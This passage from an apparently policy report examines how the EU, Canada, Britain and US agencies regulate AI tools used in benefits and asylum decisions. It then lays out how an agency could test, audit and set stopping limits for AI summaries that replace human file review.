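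The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so one that helps officials examine asylum applications is on the high-risk list even if a person decides every case. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the outcome. A system can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, spots departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

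If a French or German agency bought a summariser like the UK Home Office's, the supplier would probably call the summaries preparatory work. The authorities could reply that a summary that leaves out the warrant for Yusuf's arrest influences the outcome. A program that polishes an official's finished letter would be much more likely to qualify for the exemption. So would a checker like the Social Security Administration's Insight, as long as people write the drafts. If AI writes them, the checker has no finished human work to improve. A system that profiles people, for instance by scoring a claimant's likelihood of fraud, can't use the exemption.

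A supplier that claims the exemption must write down its assessment, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Entries for asylum tools go into a section of the database that the public can't see.

Canada's directive covers assistive tools most clearly. It applies to systems that make or support a decision, and the government's guide to its scope includes tools that present relevant information to the decision-maker. Its weak point is the score that sets a system's level, because a department that reports enough precautions, such as consultation and data checks, gets a 15% deduction. This would move a system with a raw score of 55% from level III to level II, where the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

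In Britain, a tool belongs on the register if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. Under the guidance, this includes tools that meaningfully assist a decision, even if a human makes it. The playbook also applies to assistive tools, but a department that ignores its advice faces no set penalty.

Some AI rules also leave out fixed-rule systems. M-25-21 excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and the EU law's definition of AI leaves out much the same software, so systems like Australia's Robodebt could fall outside both. Canada's directive and the British register cover automated systems whether or not they use AI, which makes more sense from a claimant's point of view.

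### Who may decide a benefits claim

American states run unemployment insurance, food benefits (SNAP) and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, largely with federal money. In return, federal law requires them to use staff hired on merit, and generally reserves eligibility decisions for those civil servants. For unemployment insurance, the merit requirement dates from 1939, when the concern was politicians giving jobs to their supporters. More recently, it has limited how much of the work states can hand to private companies.

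The rules were written to specify which people may make decisions, and they don't define when software has made one. Suppose Denise, the shift worker from Michigan, applies for SNAP. Software reads her payslips, calculates her monthly income, compares it with the limit and drafts a denial, which a merit employee approves in ten seconds. The state can say that the employee made the decision. A federal reviewer could reply that only the calculation was in doubt, and that the software did the calculation.

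The programmes also differ in how much they let software do. Many states let their systems approve or renew Medicaid coverage without a caseworker if the data match. SNAP normally requires an interview and a decision by merit staff. A state that handles both programmes through one application may therefore have to let its software complete the Medicaid half of Denise's case but leave the SNAP decision to staff. Federal officials have told states that they may automate routine SNAP tasks but must leave discretion to staff. Using a language model to summarise an interview or suggest which payslip to question is not clearly a routine task or a discretionary one.

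A cautious state may respond by banning useful tools, such as one that finds missing documents, while a bolder one may treat an official's click as a decision. Even a state that follows the rule exactly hasn't protected Denise from a careless review, because the rule covers who decides her case but doesn't require them to read her payslips.

### Advice on using AI for quality review

In December 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on quality review. It suggests that agencies combine methods of choosing cases for review, such as random sampling and targeted selection, and protect the independence of adjudicators and reviewers. It allows for using AI to look for errors, but advises agencies to first make sure they have the technical staff, computer systems and good data needed to build and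 run it.

That advice would have helped the Social Security Administration, whose hearing offices used Insight without tracking whether fewer decisions were sent back. Martin and colleagues cite the recommendation in support of continued evaluation after launch. But agencies are free to ignore it, and it predates language models that can read a whole file. It also doesn't cover how much human review an agency should keep once such a model checks every draft.

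### What US agencies have reported

AI inventories are the best evidence of whether federal agencies follow M-25-21. In its 2025 inventory, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses of AI and rated two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The share of uses rated high-impact was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. HHS presumed that 13 other uses were high-impact, then decided that none met the definition.

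One of the 13 tools extracts details from notices about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. A year earlier, HHS had classed this tool as affecting safety. HHS now says the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for decisions. That may be right if staff use the output only to follow up on missing information. But if the tool records a parent's details as complete when they aren't, nobody will follow up on the missing details.

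HHS plans a tool that would read essays from applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". It didn't even presume this tool to be high-impact, which is harder to defend. WISeR, Medicare's test of prior authorisation, is not one of HHS's two high-impact uses, although the memorandum's list includes the allocation of care under public insurance. WISeR began only in January 2026, so the 2025 inventory may have been too early to include it.

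When the April 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results varied a lot:

- Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard entries for all 90 of its high-impact tools in use. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which freed them from the requirements.
- NASA had one high-impact tool, with no completed independent review.
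- The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact tools.
- The Energy Department reclassified two tools as not high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant.
- HHS, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Transportation had neither replied nor posted an update.

Agencies write these entries themselves, so even a full set doesn't show that the tests were good. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published its first public list of AI uses in March 2026, two months late.

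Homeland Security's July update to its AI inventory generally filled in the safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had already completed. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and its justification, so the unexplained downgrade appears to break the rules.

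Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. The inventory also lists an AI translation tool for immigration interviews as in use since June 2025, but the January version listed it as not yet deployed.

Agencies hardly ever use waivers, the official way to skip a safeguard. FedScoop found one in use, at a national laboratory, for a tool that wasn't classed as high-impact. The rarity of waivers doesn't show that agencies are meeting every requirement, because reclassifying a tool is easier than obtaining a waiver. For a waiver, the chief AI officer has to assess the risk in writing, report to the budget office within 30 days and renew the waiver every year. An official who reclassifies a tool has to document why it doesn't meet the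 definition of high-impact, and some published justifications are two sentences long.

### The asylum tools and the British register

British departments were slow to use their register. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January, about a year after the government made its use compulsory for central departments.

The Home Office's two asylum tools are missing from it. The department says AI only helps caseworkers find their way around the material. That might justify leaving out a simple search box, but it is a poor reason to leave out a tool that shortens a claimant's main evidence, because the standard covers tools that assist a decision. A tool that supposedly saves 23 minutes per transcript is also hard to describe as having no significant influence.

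A register entry would describe how the tool works, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Open Rights Group and members of Parliament have had to get such basic facts through questions and information requests. The Home Office could still withhold sensitive details, and the entry wouldn't show Yusuf what his own summary left out.

### Should every AI tool face the same safeguards?

Martin and colleagues argue that scrutiny of an AI tool should increase with its autonomy, and they object to rules that apply the same safeguards to any AI that influences a decision. They were responding to a 2023 draft of the Biden administration's memorandum, which covered any tool that would "meaningfully influence" a decision on benefits. Software that checks whether a form is blank arguably does that. If many claimants used their right to opt out of it, the agency would have to run a second process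 by hand, which would slow down everyone's claim. A public consultation about a document search tool would also take time without protecting anyone.

Their objection has less force against the current American rules. The Biden administration narrowed the definition before issuing the final version, and M-25-21 has since dropped the general right to opt out and told agencies to keep safeguards in proportion to the risk. But agencies still classify a tool as either high-impact or not, and one that narrowly misses the category is subject to none of the seven requirements.

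That gives agencies a reason to rate their own tools below high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that HHS's use of the "principal basis" test might be "an opportunistic reading of the definition to avoid safeguards". FedScoop reports that Homeland Security made the same argument about ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, saying that it produces only standardised addresses. But Veterans Affairs rated most of its tools high-impact, and the Transportation Security Administration moved one of its screening tools up to that category. Some downgrades are surely correct, since a general office assistant affects few people's rights.

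Ranking tools by autonomy wouldn't solve this problem. The tool that reads family separation notices has very little autonomy, but it can affect what an official sees. An agency that wanted to avoid safeguards could accurately describe it as simple document processing.

Canada's four levels are a better answer to Martin and colleagues than a single threshold, because a minor tool gets light duties instead of none. The EU's registration rule partly addresses the other problem, since a supplier that claims an exemption must record its reasons. A government could combine the two by publishing an entry for every tool that handles evidence, with a reason for its classification, and having the agency check occasionally whether officials still open the original file. If they don't, the tool would become subject to heavier duties. Doing this for text recognition software might take an afternoon.

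Someone outside the agency would also have to read the reasons. The US budget office can already ask to see any agency's decision that a listed tool isn't high-impact. If it reviewed a random sample of these decisions each year and published those it rejected, agencies would have less reason to offer a two-sentence excuse.

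## How can an agency test whether replacing human review is safe?

Most government rules tell agencies to test AI but leave the method to them. Suppose the state agency that handles Ruth Keller's disability claim decides 40,000 claims a year and denies 60% of them. An examiner needs four hours to read a typical file, and far longer to read Ruth's, which has 1,100 pages. With an AI summary, the examiner can read and decide in an hour. If relying on the summary is safe, the agency saves 120,000 hours a year, the work of about 67 examiners.

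The agency would first define what counts as an error, then test the tool on closed cases, then run it alongside normal work without showing staff its results. No claim depends on the tool during these steps, so its mistakes can't hurt anyone. If the tool passes, the agency would run a randomised trial, then audit live cases for as long as it uses the tool.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The agency should define what counts as an error before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to reclassify embarrassing errors as minor. The Social Security Administration's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) describes two measures for state decisions. Decisional accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and its standard is 97%. Performance accuracy also counts faults that could have affected a decision, and its standard is 90.6%. The Social Security Administration's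 regulation *Performance accuracy standard* counts a file as an error if it lacks medical evidence it should have contained, even if that evidence wouldn't have changed the result.

The stricter measure is better for testing summaries, since an omission that is harmless in one file may change the decision in another. But both measures combine approvals and denials, which can obscure the error rate among denials. If a tool were 97% accurate and all its errors were wrongful denials, 5% of this agency's denials would be wrong.

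The agency therefore also needs to say which errors are worst. It might call an error grave if the examiner denies Ruth's claim because the summary invented evidence against her or mixed in another person's records. A careful reader of the file would hardly ever make that mistake, so the agency could require fewer than 1 such error per 1,000 denials. For omissions that change the result, such as the physical therapist's note on page 640, the agency could realistically require the tool to do no worse than examiners who read the file.

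### Testing on closed cases

For the first test, the agency draws a random sample of closed claims, leaving out any that the developers used to build the tool. It removes the old decisions from the files and gives the files to the tool. The agency must keep very long files in the sample, although they take the most time to mark, because a summary of 1,100 pages has to leave out more than a summary of 100 pages.

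Two experts read each file separately and list the facts that matter before they see any summary. Experts who start with the summary are likely to miss whatever it omits. For Ruth's file, the list should include the twenty-minute limit on sitting and the fact that the pain clinic's records are missing. The experts then score two summaries, one by the AI and one by an examiner, laid out to look alike, without knowing which is which. A third expert settles disagreements.

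The examiner's summary provides a human baseline, which Ho and colleagues recommend that agencies measure before they adopt a tool. They cite as a precedent the US tax agency, which records calls to its helpline and has staff review a random sample. In 2023 it reported that 91.4% of answers about tax law were accurate. The Colorado trial of AI-drafted questions also used blind marking of past claims, and Magesh and colleagues excluded any that the participating adjudicators had originally worked on.

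The agency can reuse the marked files whenever the vendor changes the model. It should keep them secret from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the tool to pass.

### How many cases are enough

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, an agency needs roughly this many random cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a 10% error rate and a margin of error of three percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases. The size of the caseload has little effect on this number, so 385 cases are enough for 40,000 claims or four million.

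If an agency makes 3,000 checks and finds no grave error, it can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 3,000 checks would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

| What the agency wants to know | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| A 10% error rate, to within 3 points | 385 |
| A 10% error rate, to within 1.5 points | about 1,540 |
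| That grave errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000, if it finds none | about 3,000 |
| The same, if it finds one | about 4,750 |
| Whether AI raises the error rate from 4% to 6% | about 1,900 with AI and 1,900 without |

The test for grave errors is demanding. A tool that makes one grave error in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still have about a one-in-four chance of making at least one during 3,000 checks. The agency should decide beforehand whether it will extend the sample to 4,750 if that happens. The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

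A small sample can be too imprecise to show whether accuracy meets a standard. In an example from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Disability Determination Services (DDS) Accuracy*, a state's measured accuracy is 94.2%, with a margin of error of 3.19 points. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 91.0% to 97.4%, so the state may or may not meet the 97% standard.

Small groups of claimants need their own samples. If 5% of claimants have limited English, a random sample of 385 will include about 19 of them. An error rate of 10% among 19 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. The agency needs about 385 claimants from that group, and must then give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself,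 according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

### Running the tool unseen

Closed cases may not include a new medical form or unusually blurry faxes, so in the next stage the tool summarises live claims, but examiners decide them without seeing its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service, where clinicians didn't see the AI's results, so the results couldn't delay care or influence their judgement.

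Public agencies can do the same. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while officials distributed rental assistance as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, which matched the model's performance in earlier tests. A randomised trial was planned next.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, finds that such trials vary a lot and have no standard method. An agency therefore has to make its own rules, including one for cases where the tool finds something important that the examiner missed. If the summary mentions the twenty-minute limit and the examiner is about to deny Ruth's claim, it would be wrong to withhold that information to protect the experiment. A reviewer can record the examiner's original decision for the test, then have it corrected before it goes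 out. The reviewer also needs to check a random sample of cases where the tool and the examiner agree, because both may have missed evidence like page 640.

### Randomising its use

To learn how examiners will behave once they have the tool's summaries, the agency has to randomly give the tool to some examiners and not others, then check both groups' final decisions against the full files. Running the tool without showing examiners the summaries can't reveal this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes several ways to run such a randomized comparison.

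Randomising claim by claim requires the fewest decisions, but an examiner who gets used to AI summaries may read less carefully when a claim comes without one. Randomising whole offices avoids this, but decisions from the same office tend to resemble each other, so the agency needs more of them. With 100 marked cases per office, even a correlation of 0.02 between them means it needs about three times as many. In a third design, the stepped wedge, every office eventually gets the tool, but in random order. This suits an agency that is rolling the tool out anyway, though the researchers have to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the rollout.

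Landau and colleagues recommend that nobody in a test end up worse off than under the old system. The agency could arrange this by having a second examiner read the whole file before any denial in the trial goes out. This protects Ruth and supplies the data on errors. But examiners who know that someone will re-read their denials may take more or less care than they would after the trial.

### Auditing live cases

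A tool that passes every test can still get worse when the vendor updates the model, the law changes or examiners stop opening files. The agency should therefore keep checking a random sample of live decisions against the full record.

Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute for testing a tool's accuracy, because some people who are wrongly denied never appeal. Suppose one tool wrongly denies 500 people and 40% of them appeal, while another wrongly denies 800 but gives such convincing reasons that only 20% appeal. If every appeal succeeds, judges reverse 200 denials by the first tool and 160 by the second, so the second looks better even though it wrongly denied 300 more people.

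Reviewing only flagged drafts is also misleading, because reviewers can't tell when errors start to rise among the drafts that the checker passes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about companies that use automated scores to decide which software changes to release. Once a company decides by score, it no longer measures the outcomes that would reveal a fault, unless it sends a random fraction of the changes for a full test.

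Social Security already pays for much of what such an audit needs. Each quarter, it reviews a random sample of about 70 approvals and 70 denials from every state. That is 280 denials a year per state, so finding no grave errors in a year's sample would suggest only that the rate is below about 1 in 93. But if all 50 states used the same summariser, the reviewers would see 14,000 denials a year, far more than the 3,000 required. They would have to compare each summary with the file, which the current review wasn't designed for.

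### Source links and missing facts

Source links like those in the Los Angeles court's assistant are easy to provide, and software can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but it can't as easily confirm that the passage supports the statement. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), small language models looked for quotations for and against 300 claims. Code checked that each quotation was genuine, and another model judged what it established. The system gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. About one in five of the verdicts it did give was wrong, even though the quotations were genuine.

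The experts' lists of facts expose omissions, which links don't, but each list requires a full reading of the file. Changing the file is a test that takes less work. The agency can move the therapist's note from page 640 to page 12, reword it or delete it, and see whether the summary changes as it should. Nobody has to reread the other 1,099 pages, but the test covers only the kinds of fact that the testers think to change.

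The same approach works for testing a checker. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. To make good errors, the developers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated the main measure.

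### Planting errors to keep officials alert

People who search X-ray images miss a larger share of targets when 2% of the images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Airports respond by adding fake guns and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. Under a European Union rule, screeners who catch too few of these must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

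An agency could similarly insert altered summaries of closed cases into examiners' work and remove them before any decision goes out. If an examiner reads 25 summaries a week and 2% of them contain a serious error, planting one more each week would triple the number of serious errors she sees and add about 4% to her work.

Errors planted to test a review have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated the realism of X-ray baggage images from one European airport with fictional threats inserted. Screeners at that airport normally caught 88% of the fictional threats, but 34% of the images had visible flaws or made no sense, such as one showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the threats because they looked fake.

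Professionals did much worse in *EduPanel* (2026), which planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right, so many seem to have noticed a problem without acting on it. An agency should therefore score both whether the official noticed a problem and whether the final decision was right.

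Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that planted errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that were planted. They also recommend counting false alarms, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Results for one person are also imprecise. If an examiner catches half of 50 planted errors in a year, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank her against colleagues.

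### A checker built differently from the drafter

Checking a draft with a different model is meant to reduce the errors that drafter and checker share, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the fact-checking study, a checking model from another family was no more independent than one from the same family. However, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different errors, so combining them helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models share more errors than weak ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

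The agency can use the closed cases to settle this for its own tools. Suppose the experts found one error in each of 100 drafts. The agency runs each candidate checker on those drafts and on 100 sound ones. A checker that catches 60 of the drafter's real errors is more useful than one that catches 90 test errors made up by its vendor but only 40 of the real ones. Besides the expense of a second contract, the main drawback is false alarms. Pavlíček and colleagues' system improved every model whose verdicts it could replace, but it also overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts.

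### Faster approvals and corrections from claimants

An agency could let examiners approve a claim from the summary but require them to read the whole file before denying one. This protects people like Ruth from omissions in the summary. A wrong approval doesn't leave anyone without money they are entitled to, though it can still cost the public a great deal.

Social Security currently checks approvals more strictly than denials. According to the Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), the law requires the agency to review at least half of the states' favourable decisions for most adult claims before they take effect. It uses a predictive model to select those most likely to be wrong. Similar reviews of denials are discretionary. A denial based on a faulty summary would therefore probably not get the second check that already exists for faster approvals.

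This safeguard takes the most staff time. If examiners spend an hour on every summary and then four hours on the file of everyone they expect to deny, the agency saves 24,000 hours a year instead of 120,000. A sorting model that sent only the likely approvals to the summariser could raise the saving to at most 48,000 hours.

Showing claimants the summary takes much less staff time. If a fifth of them reply and each reply takes half an hour to deal with, the agency spends 4,000 hours a year. It may also have to wait a week for comments and pay for translations. Good evidence is lacking on how many omissions claimants would catch, but the agency could measure this by sending summaries to a random half of claimants and having experts check the cases in both halves. It should compare replies by claimants' language and whether they have legal help, because claimants who can't read the summary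 won't correct it.

### Deciding some cases without AI

If examiners always use summaries, they may lose the ability to work without them. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes may explain part of the drop. Some regulators require regular practice. American nuclear reactor operators, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status.

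The agency could pick 5% of claims at random for examiners to decide from the file alone. An examiner who decides five claims a day would get about one of these a week. This would take 6,000 hours a year. It would also keep the human baseline up to date, so the agency could tell whether a rise in errors comes from the tool or from harder cases. Claimants in this group might wait longer, but the agency can move them up the queue.

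### An error rate at which use stops

If the agency doesn't set a limit in advance, managers can explain away a bad quarter. Suppose that 4% of denials are wrong when examiners read the files, and the agency audits 750 random denials a quarter. It could stop using the tool if at least 45 of them (6%) are wrong. A tool that matches the examiners would reach this limit by chance in fewer than one quarter in a hundred. If the true error rate doubled to 8%, the audit would reach the limit within a quarter about 98% of the time. At a true rate of 6%, the chance is only about even, so a moderate decline could take several quarters to detect. After a single confirmed grave error, the agency could pause the tool until it finds the cause.

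The Social Security Administration has a milder rule of this kind for its state agencies. Its *When we will provide performance support* requires a state to accept help, but not to stop deciding claims, if it misses two of three thresholds, including the one for performance accuracy, for two quarters in a row.

The agency can stop using the tool only if it still has people to do the work. Landau and colleagues recommend designing every system so that it can be abandoned, but admit that abandoning one is very hard after a large investment. If this agency has let 67 examiners go, it can't return to human review without creating a backlog. Gan and Gan note that training begun after a failure can't protect decisions made before the training takes effect. The agency would need to keep spare examiners, arrange to borrow some, or be able to restore an earlier version of the tool. Medicine offers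 little guidance, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited evidence on how organisations retire models in practice.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Suppose an expert needs five hours to check a summary and decision, four to read the file and one to mark them. The programme for Ruth's state would cost roughly this much:

| Activity | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| **Before full use** | |
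| Closed cases: 385 from the whole caseload and 385 from each of two small groups, with two experts | 11,550 |
| Unseen running: 1,000 claims | 5,000 |
| Randomised trial: 3,800 claims | 19,000 |
| **Every year afterwards** | |
| Audit of 3,000 random denials | 15,000 |
| 5% of claims decided without AI | 6,000 |
| Claimants' corrections | 4,000 |
| Planted errors: 1,600 summaries | 1,600 |

The tests before full use take 35,550 hours, about 30% of one year's saving. The yearly checks take 26,600 hours, or 22%, which leaves over 93,000 hours for other work. If an examiner also reads the file before every denial, only 24,000 hours of the saving remain before the yearly checks, which take more than that. The agency could then make the audit of denials much smaller, because an examiner would already have read each file.

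The audit takes up a much larger share of the time saved at a small agency, because the sample sizes don't shrink with the caseload. A state with 5,000 claims a year would save 15,000 hours and spend all of them on the audit alone. A tool that saves little time per case has the same problem. At the speeds in the Home Office's pilot, checking 3,000 asylum summaries against their transcripts would take at least 3,600 hours, which is the time the tool would save on about 9,400 interviews.

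Small states could share one audit if they use the same version of the tool and have similar files. Each state would still need to test its own examiners, because examiners in a state with a long backlog may only skim the summary.
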